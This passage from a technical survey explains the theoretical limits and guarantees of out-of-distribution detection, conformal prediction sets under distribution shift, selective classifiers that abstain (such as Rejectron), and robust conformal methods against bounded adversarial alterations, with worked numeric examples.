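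Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar inputs and outliers don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of rules with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough for detection because the training examples don't show whether the gaps between them contain familiar inputs or outliers. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little practical help because even at 28 × 28 pixels there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images.

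Fang and colleagues also found more useful conditions for learnability. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every permitted kind of outlier at once. A rule that accepts the six animals and rejects cars, buildings and random pixels might satisfy this condition. If the outliers also included wolves that look like dogs, the condition would fail. They conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

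In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened both the negative and the positive results. They showed that a lack of overlap between familiar inputs and outliers is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the program may use any rule and the number of examples it needs may depend on the problem. But detection is learnable if every outlier lies more than some known distance τ from the region of familiar inputs. The program accepts only inputs within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as it gets more data.

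This can require a lot of training data. If familiar inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ, covering it would take nearly four billion training examples. Realistic data usually occupy much less of the space, but the user still has to choose τ and a way of measuring distance. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the supports don't overlap and either the familiar or the unfamiliar data have a smoothly varying density. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. That seems plausible, but it also means that a good benchmark result may not carry over to outliers without them.

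### Coverage for every single input

Even without any shift, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every single input under every distribution can be no more informative than the random rule described earlier, which returns all six labels nine times in ten. An exact photograph will almost never have appeared in the calibration data, and the available data can't rule out that photographs extremely close to it all have some unexpected label. That could be any of the six labels, so the method must include each one with at least 90% probability. The average set then has at least 5.4 labels, whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. With 1,000 classes, it has at least 900.

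In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker requirement, 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to raise the overall target to 1 − αδ. To get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, a user would aim for 99.5% overall. Even if the errors on the other 0.5% of cases all fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. For numerical predictions with continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

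The prediction sets needed to guarantee coverage for a group grow quickly as the group gets smaller. If unfamiliar photographs make up 1% of the population and the user wants 90% coverage for them, the overall target must be 99.9%. At that target, CLIP's sets averaged 453 labels in Sharma and Dutta's test on drawings. Even then, the guarantee covers only groups that occur in the calibration population, which excludes photographs from a camera installed next year.

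Coverage can be guaranteed without excessively large prediction sets when the user names a limited number of groups in advance and calibrates each one separately. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration examples, because with fewer the threshold is infinite and every label enters the set. Guaranteeing coverage in every neighbourhood of similar inputs is usually impractical. With 2,048 features and 1,000 labelled examples, requiring coverage in every neighbourhood above a certain share of the population enlarges the prediction sets as much as requiring it in every group of that size. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still describes these limits as fundamental when a method makes no assumptions about the distribution.

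### Bounding errors and needless refusals

More can be guaranteed when a program can see unlabelled test inputs and may refuse to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a selective classifier, which gives one of two labels or refuses. Its prediction set is always a single label or, in effect, empty. Limiting its errors therefore directly limits small wrong sets, which a coverage guarantee does not do.

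The program receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from a completely different distribution. It must use a known family of rules, and one rule in that family must give the true label of every input, both in training and in use. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule to the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in the family that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that remain.
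3. Refuse to answer wherever these two rules disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule disagrees with the fitted rule on more than a chosen share ε of the test inputs.

The true rule belongs to the family and agrees with every training label, so when the algorithm stops, the true rule too can disagree with the fitted rule on at most a share ε of the test inputs. The program therefore makes at most that many errors. It rarely refuses familiar inputs because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and new inputs of the same kind seldom fall in the rejected regions.

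In the parable of the tanks, the fitted rule might classify photographs by brightness. A rule based on tank type would give every training photograph the same label as the fitted rule does, but would label American tanks in sunshine differently. Rejectron would abstain on those photographs if the batch contained enough of them.

The batch is essential because some problems are visible only across many inputs. An adversary who finds one photograph that the classifier gets wrong can submit it a thousand times, and the repetition is suspicious even though each copy may look normal. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar example with lung scans. Individual scans showing COVID might have looked unremarkable to a system trained before 2019, but a cluster of them would have stood out.

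With probability at least 1 − δ, the program refuses at most a share ε* of future inputs from the training distribution and errs on at most 2ε* of future test inputs, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the family of rules. For a simple family with d = 10, and δ = 0.01, the limits are:

| Training examples, and as many test inputs | Refusals on familiar inputs | Errors on test inputs |
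|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% |

These are worst-case bounds, and actual error rates may be much lower. But a large neural network has a VC dimension far higher than 10, so with a realistic amount of data the formula would give no useful guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families of rules, no algorithm can reduce the sum of the refusal rate on familiar inputs and the error rate on test inputs below the order of √(d/n). Halving the guaranteed total therefore takes roughly four times as many examples.

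The error rate is a share of all test inputs, including refused ones. If the program refuses 90% of them, a 6.8% error rate could mean that 68% of its answers are wrong. The refusal rate on test inputs can exceed the rate on familiar inputs by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of test and familiar inputs. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, in which case the program may refuse everything.

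Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on refusals instead of limiting them separately. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost c. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training labels, and chooses its refusals to minimise the cost under the worst of these rules. The expected cost per test input is at most

c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

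Suppose c = 0.05, as in the earlier example where a referral cost 5 and an error 100. If 10% of the test inputs come from a region with no training data and the rest are familiar, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the first term is 0.005. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the second term is about 0.030, so the limit is about 0.035, compared with 0.05 for refusing everything. With a million examples, the limit falls to 0.0054. The first term is the cost of refusing every input from the unfamiliar region if that region were known exactly, so not knowing it then adds only about 0.0004 to the guaranteed cost.

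A more cautious approach, used in KWIK learning, is to refuse to predict whenever the training data leave the label undetermined. Kalai and Kanade point out that such a program may refuse every test input even when the distribution has not shifted. Allowing a few errors avoids this problem.

Both guarantees assume that the true label depends on the input in the same way during training and use. A wolf that looks exactly like a dog breaks this assumption because the same picture would need two different labels. These results therefore don't contradict the limit on abstention or guarantee anything about penguins. An unsupervised version of Rejectron ignores the labels and rejects inputs that differ from the training data, so it can also work alongside a classifier with many classes. In a handwriting test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and added capitals to the test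 data. The simplest version of Rejectron rejected most of the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest.

### Coverage on a new source

Weighted conformal prediction can maintain coverage if the user knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Another approach assumes only that the new source is not too different from several known ones. Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, consider every source within a chosen divergence (a measure of difference) of some mixture of the training sources, and set a threshold high enough for the worst of these.

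With total variation distance, one of the permitted divergences, allowing for a larger shift requires higher coverage on the known data, and so larger prediction sets. Suppose a user has data from three hospitals, wants 90% coverage at a fourth, and assumes that the fourth is within 0.05 of some mixture of the three. A threshold that gives at least 95% coverage at each known hospital also gives at least 95% on any mixture of them. A shift of 0.05 can reduce this by at most five percentage points, so coverage at the fourth hospital is at least 90%. If the assumed distance is 0.1 or more, the calculation requires 100% coverage at the known hospitals, which generally means returning every label.

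Like any overall coverage target, this guarantee applies to the average over all the new hospital's images, so coverage can be lower on the unfamiliar ones. The user also has to guess the distance. Zou and Liu tested their method on simulated data, where they controlled the shift. In their example where ordinary split conformal prediction fails, only the amount of noise in the answers changed, while the inputs stayed the same.

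Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, try to measure the loss of coverage instead of assuming a limit on it. The loss is never more than the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, but estimating that distance from samples is impractical. The score of a test input's true label is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels. Correia and Louizos use this range to calculate, from unlabelled test inputs, an upper limit on the loss of coverage averaged over all target error rates α. They then weight the calibration examples to make this limit as small as possible. The limit may be loose, and the weights do not restore a full coverage guarantee. The method's starting assumption also fails for an input such as a penguin when the classifier has no penguin label, because the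 true label then has no score.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* treats data sources, such as hospitals, as random draws from a larger collection. The goal is a classifier whose prediction sets include each true label often enough at nearly every new hospital. Without restrictions on how hospitals differ, success at the known hospitals gives no uniform guarantee for new ones, even for linear classifiers with only two features.

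A guarantee becomes possible if each class follows a normal distribution at every hospital, with a centre and overall spread that may vary but a fixed shape. A linear classifier that meets the target at every training hospital then fails at no more than a share ε of new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training hospitals is on the order of

K² (d + ln(K/δ)) / ε²,

where K is the number of labels and d the number of features. For two labels, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Few users have data from thousands of hospitals, so the result is more useful as a reason to collect many sources than as a guarantee for a particular classifier.

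### Deliberately altered inputs

Robust conformal methods address a narrower kind of shift, in which someone alters a familiar input by no more than a stated amount. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues (2022) with showing that standard conformal sets lose coverage under such alterations, and with proposing a remedy based on adding random noise to the input.

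Given a photograph that may have been altered, the method calculates the lowest nonconformity score that each label could have on any photograph within the stated distance of it. It includes every label whose lowest score is under the usual threshold. The original photograph is within that distance, so the new set contains every label that the original's set would have contained. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α, whichever permitted alteration the attacker chooses.

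Protecting against small alterations makes the prediction sets larger. Suppose the permitted alterations can change any label's score by at most 0.1. With the usual threshold of 0.8, the method must accept labels that score up to 0.9, so the probability cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.1. As with the stricter coverage target earlier, that cutoff rules out empty sets, which were the classifier's only way to abstain on a penguin.

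Recent work tries to reduce the computation required. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes, which makes the lowest possible score easier to calculate. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one randomly perturbed copy of each input, but its guarantee is an average over that randomness, so an attacker who could rely on the noise staying fixed might break it.

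None of these methods covers alterations beyond the stated size. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study which found that people evading filters for explicit images used conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle, instead of subtle ones. A selective classifier sets no limit on the size of a change, but it may refuse to answer. In Kalai and Kanade's version, if an attacker alters 5% of a batch without changing the true labels, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises by at most 5% of the penalty for a refusal.

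### Assumptions, promises and costs

| Approach | Assumption | Promise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for each class | Known classes look as they did in calibration | At least 1 − α coverage of each known class | Abstains on at most a share α of outliers that look like a known class |
| Distance-based outlier detection | Every outlier is more than a known distance τ from the familiar region | Very few errors with enough data | Possibly billions of examples |
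| Coverage for every group of share δ or more | New inputs come from the calibration source | At least 1 − α coverage in each group | Sets about as large as for a 1 − αδ target |
| Selective classification | One fixed true rule from a known family, and a batch of unlabelled test inputs | Few errors on test inputs and few refusals on familiar ones | Much data, and possibly refusal of most unfamiliar inputs |
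| Selective classification with a price | The same, with a known price for refusals | Expected cost near the price times the total variation distance | Much data, and a guarantee only for the total cost |
| Worst-case threshold over several sources | The new source is within a chosen distance of a mixture of known ones | At least 1 − α average coverage on the new source | Larger sets everywhere, and every label if the distance is too great |
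| Learning from many sources | New sources come from the same collection, and classes have normal distributions of fixed shape | The target recall for each label on most new sources | Possibly thousands of training sources |
| Robust conformal prediction | Alterations of familiar inputs stay within a stated size | At least 1 − α coverage after any such alteration | Larger sets and fewer abstentions |
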